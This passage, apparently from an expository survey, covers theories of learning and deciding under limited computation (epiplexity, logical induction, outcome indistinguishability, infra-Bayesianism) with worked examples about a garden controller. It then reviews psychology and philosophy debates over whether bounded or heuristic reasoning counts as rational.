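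To test whether model error caused this difference, Jia and colleagues lowered the numerical precision of the block-pushing models without changing the task. The failures shifted from missed plans to overrated ones, and once precision was low enough, averaging the demonstrations worked better than using the model to refine them.

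## Guarantees for agents without a true model

In the wall task, the planner's model kept predicting success for plans that failed, and the researchers' check for unfamiliar outcomes did not catch those plans. An agent can correct a systematic error only if it has a test that reveals the error, and its tests have to run within the same limits as its model. Some errors will therefore pass every test it can run. To guard against those errors, the agent has to choose actions with acceptable results even when the model is wrong.

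### What looks random to a limited observer

A wrong forecast may be due to chance or to a pattern that the agent has missed. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, argue that the boundary between the two depends on how much computation the observer can do. They consider all programs that can, within a time limit T, draw samples of data and calculate the probability of any given sample. If |P| is the length of program P in bits, the best program P* for data X is the one that minimises

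|P| + E[log₂(1/P(X))],

where E is the average over the data that the source might produce. The second term is the number of bits it takes to record the data with the program's help. Finzi and colleagues call the length of the best program the epiplexity of the data, S_T(X) = |P*|. The other part, H_T(X) = E[log₂(1/P*(X))], is the time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity measures the structure that the observer can find, and time-bounded entropy measures what looks like noise to it.

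Suppose the garden controller can choose between two programs. A 20-bit program always gives rain a one-in-three chance, and a 40-bit program gives separate chances for days after rain and days after dry weather. Recording a day's weather takes 0.918 bits with the first and 0.805 bits with the second. Counting the program's own length, the shorter program is better for 100 days (112 bits against 120), and the longer one is better for 1,000 days (845 bits against 938). The 1,000 days of data then divide into 40 bits of structure and 805 bits of noise.

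Both of these programs are fast, so the time limit makes no difference. It matters a great deal for the output of a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no fast test can tell from truly random bits. If a 128-bit seed produces a million bits, an observer with unlimited time sees only 128 bits of randomness, because it can try every seed. Finzi and colleagues prove that for observers limited to polynomial time, the time-bounded entropy of an n-bit output is at least

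n − 2 − nε,

where ε is the tiny advantage that the best fast test can have. The epiplexity is at most a constant plus nε. To a limited observer, the string is almost entirely noise, with practically nothing to learn. Modern cryptography relies on such generators, although nobody has proved that they exist.

An agent whose remaining errors look random cannot conclude that no better model exists. Finzi and colleagues illustrate this with three cellular automata, each a row of cells that changes step by step according to a deterministic rule that fits in eight bits. They trained neural networks to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. The networks quickly mastered rule 15, which produces a repeating pattern. On rule 54 they improved slowly and learned a lot of structure. On rule 30 they made no progress, so its output counted as pure noise, even though the rule itself predicts that output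 exactly.

More computation can make the best model shorter. In another experiment with rule 54, networks with a small computing budget did best by predicting the final row directly, which meant learning a growing collection of moving patterns and what happens when they collide. Above a certain budget, networks that worked through the intermediate steps did best, and the estimated epiplexity suddenly dropped. Sunehag described this trade-off between computation and description length.

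The numbers in these experiments are estimates, since nobody can search through all programs. The simplest method, which Finzi and colleagues admit is not rigorous, adds up how far a network's loss stays above its final value during training. A more rigorous method takes two to ten times as long and usually gives estimates several times smaller, though the two methods tend to rank data sets in the same order.

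### Prices that no cheap strategy can beat

As Savage's bet showed, an ideal Bayesian cannot be unsure of a digit of π. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) sets a standard for reasoners that can be unsure of such facts. A slow process proves theorems one after another, and the reasoner gives a probability to every sentence in a formal language, including those the process has not reached. Each probability is the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false.

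A trader is any polynomial-time computable strategy for buying and selling these shares. It exploits the reasoner if its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit. A logical inductor is a reasoner that no trader can exploit.

Suppose a reasoner keeps charging 15 cents for "the next digit of π is a 7", although only a tenth of the digits are 7s. A trader can put 10% of its money into these shares and 90% into shares that the next digit is not a 7, at 85 cents each. If the digit is a 7, the trader keeps two-thirds of its money. Otherwise it gains 6%. If each bet is settled before the next, the trader's money doubles about every 64 digits, and it can never lose more than it started with. A logical inductor's price therefore cannot stay at 15 cents. Unless there is a fast way to predict remote digits, the price approaches 10 cents, which is the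 sensible answer to Savage's bet.

The same argument applies to any lasting bias that a fast program could detect. If claims priced at 30 cents turned out true 80% of the time, a trader could get rich by buying them, even without knowing why they were underpriced. The reasoner's average error on such a series of claims goes to zero if it learns the answers soon enough. If the answers come too slowly, the average error keeps returning towards zero but can drift away in between.

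A logical inductor also learns to respect logical relations between claims before it can check the claims themselves. If a program cannot output both 0 and 1, the prices of "it outputs 0" and "it outputs 1" come to total at most $1, even when the program would take far too long to run. The inductor can also price claims about itself. One such claim, which resembles the controller's contrary circuit, is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. Its price approaches 50 cents.

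Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable algorithm meets the standard. It simulates a growing list of traders and each day finds prices at which their combined trades can gain almost nothing. But the guarantees hold only in the limit, or come with poor bounds on how long they take to apply. Changing the prices on any finite number of days does not stop a reasoner from being a logical inductor, so one that gave absurd answers for its first billion days could still qualify. The algorithm also wastes resources and does not choose what to think about. Its creators call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

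### A fixed family of tests

An agent with a finite life needs a guarantee that applies after a finite amount of data. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, obtain one by choosing the tests in advance. Each test looks at a case and its outcome, then accepts or rejects. Sometimes the outcome is real, and sometimes a computer has drawn it at random using the predictor's own probabilities. The predictor satisfies outcome indistinguishability, with tolerance ε, if every test A in the chosen family has

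|Pr[A accepts a real outcome] − Pr[A accepts a simulated outcome]| ≤ ε.

Suppose a test for the garden controller accepts a day if it is wet and follows a wet day. The test accepts 1/3 × 0.60 = 20% of real days. If the controller always forecasts 0.33, the test accepts only 11% of simulated days. The gap is 0.089, so the controller fails at a tolerance of 0.05. Dividing the gap by the share of days that follow rain gives 0.27, which is how much too low the forecast is on those days.

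A predictor can improve by failing tests:

1. Start with a forecast of 0.5 for every case.
2. Look for a test with a gap larger than ε.
3. Shift the forecasts by up to ε in the direction that closes the gap.
4. Repeat until every test passes.

Each shift reduces the average squared distance between the forecasts and the true probabilities by at least ε², where ε is the tolerance. That distance is at most 0.25 at the start, so a tolerance of 0.05 allows at most 100 shifts, however complicated the environment is. Dwork and colleagues show that the finished predictor need only be about s/ε² in size, where s is the size of the tests.

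If the tests can also see the forecasts, passing them amounts to multicalibration for a closely related family of groups. A predictor is multicalibrated if it is well calibrated within every group in a chosen collection. Among the cases in a group that receive a forecast of v, a share of about v must come true. The constant forecast of 0.33 is calibrated over all days but not over days that follow rain. *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) measures the error by the largest value of

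|E[(p(x) − p*(x)) × d(x) × 1(p(x) ∈ Λ)]|

over all tests d and all bands of forecasts Λ. Here p is the predictor, p* is the truth, and the last factor keeps only the cases whose forecast lies in the band. The same paper gives a bound on how much data a learner needs to make this error small.

Adding tests does not take much more data. By Hoeffding's inequality, an auditor needs about 9,800 independent records to check one fixed predictor against 1,000 tests, to within 0.05 and with 99% confidence. For a million tests, the auditor needs about 15,300.

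The guarantee is weak for rare conditions. A test confined to a group with only 2% of cases cannot have a gap above 0.02, so at a tolerance ε of 0.05 the forecasts for that group could be completely wrong and still satisfy the guarantee. An agent that cares about a rare event has to lower ε, and the number of shifts and the amount of data grow with 1/ε².

### When the tests can question the predictor

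Dwork and colleagues imagine a medical board auditing a program that predicts whether patients will survive for five years. The board might see only patients and their outcomes, or it might also see the program's forecasts for those patients. It might also request forecasts for other patients, or read the program's code.

Making a program that passes is much harder once the board can ask questions. The size limit rises from s/ε² to about

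s × q^(c/ε²),

where q is the number of questions a test may ask and c is a constant. If the board can read the code, the limit is larger still. Under a plausible assumption about how long it takes to count tightly connected groups in a network, Dwork and colleagues prove that an increase of roughly this kind is unavoidable for some environments. A test that can query the predictor can use its computing power. It takes the predictor's answers to moderately hard questions and uses them to check its answers to harder ones. They conclude that auditors of risk-prediction programs should at least be able to query them.

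A predictor can pass all the tests and still be far from the truth. Suppose half of all patients are certain to survive and half are certain to die, but no fast program can tell which are which. Forecasting a 50% chance of survival for every patient then passes every fast test, although each forecast is wrong by 50 percentage points. A better forecaster would need more computing power or more information about the patients.

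### Betting against someone who knows more

Someone who has that information could use it against the agent. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) describes a bettor, Bob, who faces two yes-or-no questions and thinks yes and no are equally likely for each. An opponent, Omega, chooses which question to ask, and Bob wins $1.10 if he is right and loses $1 if he is wrong. He expects to make an average of 5 cents, so he bets. But Omega can predict both the true answers and Bob's, and asks a question Bob will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob is right about both questions only a quarter of the time, so he loses an average of 47.5 cents per bet.

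Each of Bob's probabilities is correct for its own question, but he wrongly assumes that Omega's choice of question has nothing to do with his answers. Gelb's other bettor, Ingrid, makes no assumption about how Omega chooses. She considers every possibility, finds that each bet is a losing bet in the worst case, and declines to play.

Ingrid follows infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed for agents whose hypotheses do not include the true environment. In the AXRP podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy said that the theory borrows from imprecise probability, previously used mostly by decision theorists and economists. The agent replaces a single probability distribution with a set of distributions, called a credal set. It values each action by the lowest average reward that any distribution in the set gives, and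 chooses the action with the highest value.

Suppose an agent knows only that a coin's chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.7. It can take a bet that pays 1 if the coin lands heads, or a sure payment of 0.45. It might also be able to bet on tails, or to split its stake evenly between heads and tails.

| Choice | Chance of heads 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.7 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
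| Take the sure payment | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Bet on tails | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Half on each side | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Given a choice between heads and the sure payment, the infra-Bayesian agent takes the payment. A Bayesian who considers every chance from 0.4 to 0.7 equally likely values the bet at 0.55 and takes the bet. On average, the infra-Bayesian earns 0.10 less per flip than the Bayesian if the true chance is 0.55, and 0.05 more if it is 0.4. If the infra-Bayesian can split its stake, it does, because the split guarantees 0.50. A combination of bets can have a better worst case than either bet alone.

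### Learning part of the truth

An infra-Bayesian agent starts with many hypotheses, each of which assigns a credal set to every action, and learns which of them fit. Diffractor (Appel) and Vanessa Kosoy (2020) explain in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* that the agent cannot learn the whole environment but may be able to learn some property of it, such as "every other bit is a 0". A hypothesis of this kind leaves everything else open, so it can be true even if the rest of the environment is too complex for the agent to represent or changes in ways the agent could not track.

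Several hypotheses can then be true at once. If the coin's chance of heads always stays between 0.5 and 0.7, both "between 0.4 and 0.7" and "between 0.5 and 0.7" are true. The second guarantees 0.50 from betting on heads. An agent that learned successfully would come to rely on the second and take the bet, because the sure payment is at least 0.05 per flip below that guarantee.

Updating a credal set is more complicated than applying Bayes' rule to each member. In an example from Diffractor and Kosoy, an agent sees the result of a fair coin flip and then says "heads" or "tails". In the first possible environment, it earns 1 point for naming the side that came up. In the second, it earns 0.5 points after tails whatever it says, while after heads it earns 1 point for saying "tails" and nothing for saying "heads". Saying "tails" after tails is never worse in either environment, so the agent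 only has to plan what to say after heads.

| Answer to heads | Average in first environment | Average in second environment | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Before the coin lands, "tails" is the better plan. If the agent then sees heads and forgets about the tails case, each answer earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so the agent no longer has a reason to keep to the plan.

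The solution is for the agent to remember the value that tails would have contributed, which was 0.50 in the first environment and 0.25 in the second. Adding these amounts back restores the figures in the table. Each member of the agent's set therefore consists of a distribution μ, a weight λ and an offset b, and assigns a reward function f the value λE_μ[f] + b. When an observation rules out a possibility, the agent adds to b the value that possibility would have contributed. If the set has only one member, the rule reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating.

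### Regret against a worst-case benchmark

Kosoy (2025), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, proves a limit on regret for an agent that repeatedly chooses between options, each with a fixed but unknown credal set. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, extend the theory to a much wider range of problems. For a true hypothesis M, regret after T rounds is

T × (the best reward that M guarantees) − (the agent's average total reward),

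in the worst environment that M allows. An agent with low regret against all its hypotheses does at least about as well as the most favourable true one guarantees, and it can do better if the environment is not hostile.

This benchmark is less demanding than the usual one, which compares the agent with the best policy in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy chose it because an earlier result showed that, in some of these problems, regret against the hindsight benchmark must grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

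Their learning method is a prediction market, an idea they take partly from *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), the short account of logical induction. Each hypothesis has a bettor that profits when the hypothesis is true and the market's forecasts contradict it. The market sets its odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. No bettor can keep profiting forever, so the forecasts cannot keep contradicting a true hypothesis.

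The market also needs a pessimist, a bettor that profits when rewards fall short of the forecast. Suppose a true hypothesis implies only that an option's reward is at least 0.7. If the actual reward is 0.8 and the market keeps forecasting 0.9, the forecast is always too high but never contradicts the hypothesis.

For tasks that consist of T separate episodes of H steps, with S states and A actions, Appel and Kosoy prove that regret can be as low as about

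H × √(S³AT),

leaving out logarithmic factors. The best earlier limit grew as T^(2/3). With a hundred times as many episodes, the new limit on regret per episode falls to a tenth, while the old one falls only to about a fifth. The new limit depends more heavily on the number of states, however. Ignoring constants and putting rewards on the same scale, it is lower than the old one only after about S⁷ × A episodes. With 10 states and 2 actions, that is 20 million.

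Appel and Kosoy acknowledge two other limits. Their upper and lower bounds on regret do not match, so the best achievable rate remains unknown for many problems. Their algorithm is also not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one could match its dependence on T. This is a serious gap in a theory for agents with limited computation, because finding the best response to the hypotheses may require too much computation even though the hypotheses can be much simpler than the environment.

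### An experiment with a trap

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small infra-Bayesian agent and compared it with Bayesian ones. The agents chose between two options, one of which gave a point 70% of the time and the other 30%. In "risky" worlds, the 70% option also had a small chance of losing 1,000 points. The reported figures imply a 1% chance per choice, over 100 choices. The infra-Bayesian agent learned the ordinary rewards in the usual way, but it did not assign a probability to being in a risky world and instead prepared for the worse case.

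| Share of worlds that were risky | Agent | Median regret | Runs with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior, but no better than one with the right prior. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret was 39.6, about a hundred times the Bayesian's. An agent would lose that much by choosing the worse option 99 times.

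The Bayesian's failure depended on a very confident prior. The trap takes away an average of 10 points per choice, and without the trap, the higher-scoring option earns only 0.4 points more than the other. A Bayesian should therefore avoid that option if it puts the chance of a risky world above 4%. One that began at 10% would also have learned to avoid it. The experiment shows the value of caution about rare disasters, but a less confident prior would also have made the Bayesian cautious.

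In a second test, one option gave a point with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities could change at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second option, which guaranteed it an average of at least 0.4 points per step. Aryal and colleagues note that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the allowed range would have made the same choice.

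They also tested the agent on Newcomb's problem. The agent can take a closed box alone or together with a second box containing $1, and the closed box holds $10 only if a predictor expects the agent to take it alone. Taking only the closed box is best if the predictor is right more than 55% of the time, and the agent switched its choice at that threshold. It knew all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so the experiment tested its decision rule and not its learning.

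All these problems are tiny, with a few outcomes and no changing state for the agent to track. Aryal and colleagues add that the agent's regret still grew in proportion to time, unlike that in Appel and Kosoy's theorems.

### Unexplained good luck

Matolcsi (2023), in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, calls the guarantees that infra-Bayesianism can prove for general environments "pretty weak", though better than those of classical learning theory. An agent can have low regret against all its hypotheses and still behave foolishly in an environment that is more favorable than any of them predicts.

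Suppose an agent loses 1 point on each wet day and another 0.1 points, for no benefit, whenever it takes a certain action. A flaw in its policy makes it take this action every day for as long as rain falls on exactly the square-free days, those whose number is not divisible by any square above 1, such as 4, 9 or 25. About 61% of days are square-free.

If the agent's only hypothesis is that the weather can be anything, its worst case is rain every day, when it loses 1 point a day. Under the square-free pattern it would lose only 0.61 + 0.1 = 0.71 points a day. The flaw therefore doesn't increase the worst-case loss, and the policy has no regret. But if the real weather followed the pattern, the agent would needlessly lose 0.1 points every day.

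A partly correct hypothesis can rule out the flaw. Suppose the agent also considers the hypothesis that days divisible by 4 or 9 are always dry and the weather on other days can be anything. The worst case is then rain on all the remaining days, which make up 67% of the total, for a loss of 0.67 points a day. The square-free pattern also fits this hypothesis, and the flawed policy loses 0.71 points a day under that pattern. The policy now has a regret of 0.04 points a day, so an agent with low regret cannot have this flaw. Ordinary learning theory would need a hypothesis that described the pattern exactly.

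Matolcsi worries that the agent needs hypotheses detailed enough to account for most of the good things that happen to it. He imagines an agent that has learned that a hot stove always burns and expects everything it has no model of to be as bad as possible. Then the rain stops and the agent finds a coin in its pocket. None of its hypotheses explains why these good things happened when it expected the worst, so the guarantee no longer applies and the agent could touch the stove.

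One possible remedy is a hypothesis that events unrelated to the stove cause no more than a certain average loss. Matolcsi objects that the average must be taken over some period. If the period is fixed, luck will eventually contradict the hypothesis. If it is the agent's whole life, the agent may have to spend much of its life testing the hypothesis.

In the discussion of Matolcsi's post, a defender of the theory replies that an agent must sometimes try unpromising actions to learn at all, and that early chemists must have looked just as foolish. Matolcsi answers that his agent has already finished exploring the stove, and that a change in the weather should not make it explore the stove again. The defender accepts that the regret guarantee alone does not rule out touching the stove. But a natural algorithm that meets the guarantee would follow the policy that is best under some hypothesis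 that still fits the evidence, so it would touch the stove only if such a policy included doing so.

The defender then tries to strengthen the guarantee by requiring the agent to settle on a policy that stays best when a little random noise disturbs the environment. The defender acknowledges that this fails because two hypotheses can both be true while no single policy is best for both.

Neither theory guarantees much when mistakes are irreversible. Suppose one of two doors leads to permanent reward and the other to permanent loss, and nothing distinguishes them. No policy can have low regret in both possible worlds, because the agent cannot learn which door is which without going through one. The theorems that guarantee learning therefore assume the agent can recover from its mistakes.

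## Are the errors rational? The dispute in psychology and philosophy

Psychologists and philosophers disagree about how to judge a systematic error that theory can explain. Some don't count a mistake as a failure of reason if the best use of a limited brain would produce it. Others say it is still a mistake, even if there is a good excuse for it.

### Biases measured against probability theory

In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) argued that people judge probabilities with a few heuristics, simple rules that replace a hard question with an easier one. For example, people judge how likely a man is to be a librarian by how closely he resembles their idea of a librarian. Such rules usually work well, but they cause systematic errors. Judging by resemblance, for instance, ignores some factors that affect probability.

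In one experiment, people read personality sketches of individuals from a group of 100 engineers and lawyers. Some participants were told that the group had 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others were told the reverse. Under Bayes' rule, the odds that a given sketch described an engineer should have been (0.7/0.3)² = 5.44 times as high for the participants told there were 70 engineers. Both sets of participants gave nearly the same probabilities. They used the proportions correctly when they had no sketch, answering 70% and 30%. But when they read a sketch of "Dick" that contained nothing relevant to either profession, both sets answered 50%.

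Another question was which of two hospitals has more days in a year when over 60% of the babies born are boys, a large one with about 45 births a day or a small one with about 15. Of 95 students, 53 said the two would be about the same, and the rest split evenly between the large and the small hospital. If boys and girls are equally likely, the small hospital has about 55 such days a year and the large one about 25.

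The argument for calling these answers errors is strong. The participants had all the information they needed, and anyone who bet on the wrong answers would lose money. Tversky and Kahneman report that several biases remained when experimenters paid for accuracy, and that experienced researchers also trusted small samples too much. Probability theory gives a standard that does not depend on any theory of the brain, so nobody can excuse an error by proposing a new mental limit.

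### The best program for the machine

No brain or computer can follow probability theory in every case, because exact inference can take far too long. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) proposed bounded optimality as a standard for artificial intelligence because a real machine can meet it. The machine needs only to run the program that performs best in its environment, out of those it is able to run.

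This standard applies to whole programs, so a bounded-optimal program can make a decision that looks foolish, because the extra code needed to avoid it might slow down more important decisions. Because finding the best program can be very hard, Russell and Subramanian define a weaker property, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program has this property if, on a machine faster by some constant factor, it does at least as well as the best program does on the original machine, in all sufficiently complex environments.

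Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, apply the idea to people. For a brain B, the resource-rational procedure h is the one that maximises

E[u(result)] − E[cost(t, ρ, λ)]

over all the procedures that B can carry out. Here u(result) is the value of the judgement or decision that follows, t is the time the procedure takes, ρ is the amount of mental resources it ties up, and λ is what those resources would be worth in other uses.

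Suppose the garden controller earns points for correctly forecasting whether it will rain tomorrow, but loses points for using its battery.

| Procedure | Correct | Battery penalty | Net score at 10 points per correct forecast | Net score at 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always forecast "dry" | 67% | 0 | 6.7 | 13.3 |
| Forecast the same weather as today | 73% | 0.1 | 7.2 | 14.6 |
| Run a detailed weather model | 85% | 1.5 | 7.0 | 15.5 |

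The controller's mistakes on days when the weather changes are resource-rational at 10 points, because at that value it should copy today's weather, but not at 20 points.

Lieder and Griffiths think evolution, childhood development and learning have already found good procedures for most decisions, so their theory doesn't require people to solve this equation in their heads. Because these three processes also had limited information, a second version of the equation averages over all the environments that fit what the agent, or its ancestors, could have learned.

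1. Describe what a mental ability is for, as a problem with an ideal solution.
2. Propose a set of procedures that the mind might use to approximate that solution, along with their costs and the value of greater accuracy.
3. Find the procedure with the best trade-off.
4. Compare its predictions with what people do.
5. If the predictions are wrong, revise the problem or the assumed limits and repeat. Stop when the assumptions are realistic enough.

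Lieder and Griffiths suggest redefining a cognitive bias as a departure from resource rationality instead of a departure from logic or probability theory. People can still fail by this standard. Lieder and Griffiths cite Holmes and Cohen's finding that people making quick visual judgements gather more evidence than the highest-earning strategy calls for. The same people would seem to decide too soon if they were measured against perfect accuracy.

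*Mathematics for and by human cognition* (2026) claims that mental limits are critical for breakthroughs in mathematics because they lead people to compact and general ideas. This is bolder than saying that people use a small memory well, because it implies that a larger memory might have produced worse mathematics, which is much harder to test.

### When a biased rule predicts better

Lieder and Griffiths defend shortcuts as a way to save effort. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, argue that a shortcut can be more accurate than a thorough method even if thinking costs nothing. Their explanation uses a standard result in statistics. When a rule learns from a random sample of data, its average squared error is

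bias² + variance + noise,

where bias is the systematic part of the error, variance measures how much the rule's answer changes from one sample to another, and noise is the part of the outcome that no rule can predict.

Suppose the controller has ten beds with different ideal watering times. The average squared difference between a bed's ideal time and the overall average is 4 (in minutes squared). Each test of a bed gives its ideal time plus random error with a variance of 36. The controller can either water every bed for the average time across all tests or water each bed for the average time from its own tests. The table gives each method's squared error relative to the ideal times.

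| Tests per bed | One time for all beds | A separate time for each bed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 + 0.9 = 4.9 | 0 + 9 = 9 |
| 8 | 4 + 0.45 = 4.45 | 0 + 4.5 = 4.5 |
| 16 | 4 + 0.225 = 4.2 | 0 + 2.25 = 2.25 |

With four tests per bed, the single time is better overall, even though it systematically gives thirsty beds too little water. The separate times are unbiased, but they overfit, meaning that they vary with random error in the tests as well as with real differences between beds.

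Gigerenzer and Brighton's best-known example is take-the-best, a rule for judging which of two things is larger on some measure. For instance, someone deciding which of two cities has more people might consider whether each has a football team in the top league.

1. Rank the cues by validity, which is the share of correct answers each gives when it distinguishes between two cities.
2. Go down the list until a cue favours one city over the other.
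3. Choose that city and ignore all the remaining cues.

Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared take-the-best with multiple regression, which calculates a weight for every cue, and with tallying, which counts the cues on each side and weights them equally. They used 20 sets of real data, on subjects such as school dropout rates, fitting each method to half of a data set and testing it on the other half. On average, regression fitted the first half best but predicted the second half worst. Take-the-best predicted best, although it looked up an average of only 2.4 cues while the other methods looked up 7.7. Experienced decision theorists had expected it to do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression.

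These results show that a simple rule can beat a complex one that overfits, but not that ignoring information is the best response to scarce data. With four tests per bed, the controller could set each bed's time one third of the way from the overall average to that bed's own average. This uses all the data and reduces the squared error to about 3.6, compared with 4.9 for the single time. To choose the right fraction, though, the controller has to know roughly how much the beds differ and how noisy the tests are.

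*Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) derives take-the-best's ordering of cues as optimal for an agent that is unsure how reliable its cues are. In this analysis, the agent should stop early even if checking more cues would take no time or effort. This supports take-the-best as a way to reason but doesn't show that most people use it. *Homo heuristicus Outnumbered* (2011) challenges Gigerenzer and Brighton's evidence that most people use such rules, including their reanalysis of earlier experiments.

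### Useful falsehoods in science

Some philosophers of science defend deliberate errors. The ideal gas model assumes that molecules take up no space and don't attract each other. Both assumptions are false, but the model predicts the pressure of ordinary air very well. In *True Enough*, Catherine Elgin calls such assumptions "felicitous falsehoods". She argues that they help people understand real gases by revealing a pattern that the gases share with the model and that a more complete description would obscure. On this view, a theory can give understanding even if parts of it are false, and scientists need not plan to replace those parts.

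Robert Batterman argues that scientists cannot remove some falsehoods without losing the explanation. For example, physicists explain the sharp change when a liquid boils by treating the liquid as if it had infinitely many particles, because their equations give a perfectly sharp change only in that case. Michael Strevens disagrees, arguing that such falsehoods are valuable for the truths they convey. In his view, scientists who leave out the attraction between molecules are conveying that it makes no difference to the result.

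Both accounts fit a value-equivalent model, which is wrong only about things that do not affect the agent's task. But a falsehood in an agent's internal model is safe only if the agent or its designer can tell where it stops being harmless. A physicist knows that the ideal gas theory fails at high pressure and can switch to a better one, whereas the controller whose model left out floods had no way of knowing when that omission would start to matter.

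### Limits chosen after the fact

The fifth step of Lieder and Griffiths's method allows researchers to revise the assumed limits until the model fits. Rahnev (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis versus resource-rational humans*, objects that this freedom lets a researcher make almost any behaviour in a typical experiment look close to rational. For example, people often give too little weight to probabilities stated by an experimenter. The same data may fit both an account in which they decide optimally from a distorted internal record of the probabilities and one in which they apply a poor decision rule to a less distorted record.

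In the soil probe example, the best learners with one to five memory states are right 50%, 60%, 69%, 77% and 83.5% of the time. Any score between 50% and 83.5% is therefore within five percentage points of one of these optimal scores. A psychologist who chooses the number of states after seeing people's scores is almost guaranteed to find a close match.

Rahnev therefore says that claims about human rationality need models with no free parameters, in which the researcher fixes every limit in advance. He adds that people often fall short of the optimum even in very simple laboratory tasks, and that nobody could list all the environments that the second version of the formula requires. He still considers the method useful. By analogy, people who set out to run a kilometre do not sprint, and measuring how quickly their muscles tire helps explain their speed even if they don't choose the best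 possible pace.

Davis and Marcus (2020), in *Computational limits don't fully explain human cognitive limitations*, are more critical. They point to people who drive drunk or die while taking selfies, and to parachutists who forget to pull the cord. They also note that ordinary people can greatly improve their memory with tricks such as imagining items along a familiar route. This improvement is a problem for claims of bounded optimality because it shows that the same brain can run a better program, at least after some practice.

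Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Advancing rational analysis to the algorithmic level*, reply that a resource-rational mind only has to do well on average across the situations it is adapted to. Deciding how long to think also takes effort, so even such a mind will sometimes be too hasty. They suggest that human memory may suit the problems of our ancestors, such as finding their way, better than modern ones such as learning a ten-digit number. The point about averages is correct, so a list of foolish acts cannot settle the dispute. But the appeal to ancestral problems gives researchers another assumption to adjust, unless there is independent evidence about what those problems were.

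They also agree with Rahnev that their method cannot prove that people are rational. They describe optimality as an assumption that helps researchers find good models, and say that people may be far from rational in some situations. This is more cautious than their original article, where they wrote that people's ways of making decisions "appear to be surprisingly resource-rational".

### Rational by which standard?

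Even if people used their resources optimally, philosophers could still ask whether they ought to. Colombo (2020), in *Resource-rationality as a normative standard of human rationality*, accepts resource-rational analysis as a method but not as a norm. A classic argument for following probability theory is that a person who violates it may accept a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Colombo doubts that such arguments carry over to resource rationality. If the norm instead comes from survival and reproduction, researchers have to show that resource-rational people survive and reproduce more. They also have to say how large a departure from the optimum counts as irrational, since Lieder and Griffiths expect even good minds to fall short of it.

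Lieder and Griffiths answer that the norm comes from expected utility, because a resource-rational mind does as well as it can for its goals within its limits. They accept that any verdict must specify the person's goals, limits and environment, and the kind of rationality in question. This makes their standard more precise, but it does not resolve Colombo's doubt about whether the usual arguments for expected utility still apply to an agent that can only approximate it.

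In *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are (Epistemically) Rational?*, Levy (2023) distinguishes epistemic rationality, which concerns what to believe given the evidence, from instrumental rationality, which concerns how to achieve a goal. Probability theory is a standard for belief, but resource rationality depends on goals and costs, so Levy considers it a standard for action. In his view, defenders of resource rationality have changed the question instead of showing that people's beliefs are rational.

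Levy also denies that approximating Bayes' rule makes a mind rational. His main example is a theory that people run a few rough mental simulations, using approximately correct physics, to judge whether a tower of bricks will fall. Physicists would run far more simulations to be sure of getting close to the right answer. Levy argues that "approximation" normally means either a deliberate attempt to save effort or a method that comes close to the correct result, and that the mental process is usually neither.

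Estimates based on a few simulations can clearly violate probability theory. Suppose a tower has a 70% chance of falling and a 60% chance of falling with its red bricks in front. A person runs five simulations to estimate the first probability and another five to estimate the second. The second estimate will be higher a quarter of the time. This is a conjunction fallacy, because falling with the red bricks in front is one way of falling and so cannot be more likely than falling at all. The error here is random, so the average of many people's estimates would be correct. A consistent fallacy needs another explanation, and Levy cites a proposal by Bass and colleagues that people simulate only part of the scene.

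Levy accepts that a more forgiving standard may suit everyday judgement but wants to keep the full Bayesian standard, especially for science. Much of this disagreement disappears if writers say which standard they are using when they call an error rational or irrational. The remaining question, how much better the same brain could do, is empirical.

### Evidence that moves people the wrong way

Limited resources can easily explain why people respond too little to evidence. Some critics therefore point to cases where people become more confident in a belief after seeing evidence against it, especially when the belief is part of their identity. In a 1975 experiment, C. Daniel Batson gave a fake news report to people who believed that Jesus was the Son of God. According to the report, archaeologists had found letters in which the New Testament's writers admitted that this was untrue. Believers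 who accepted the report became more convinced that Jesus was divine, while those who rejected it kept their original view.

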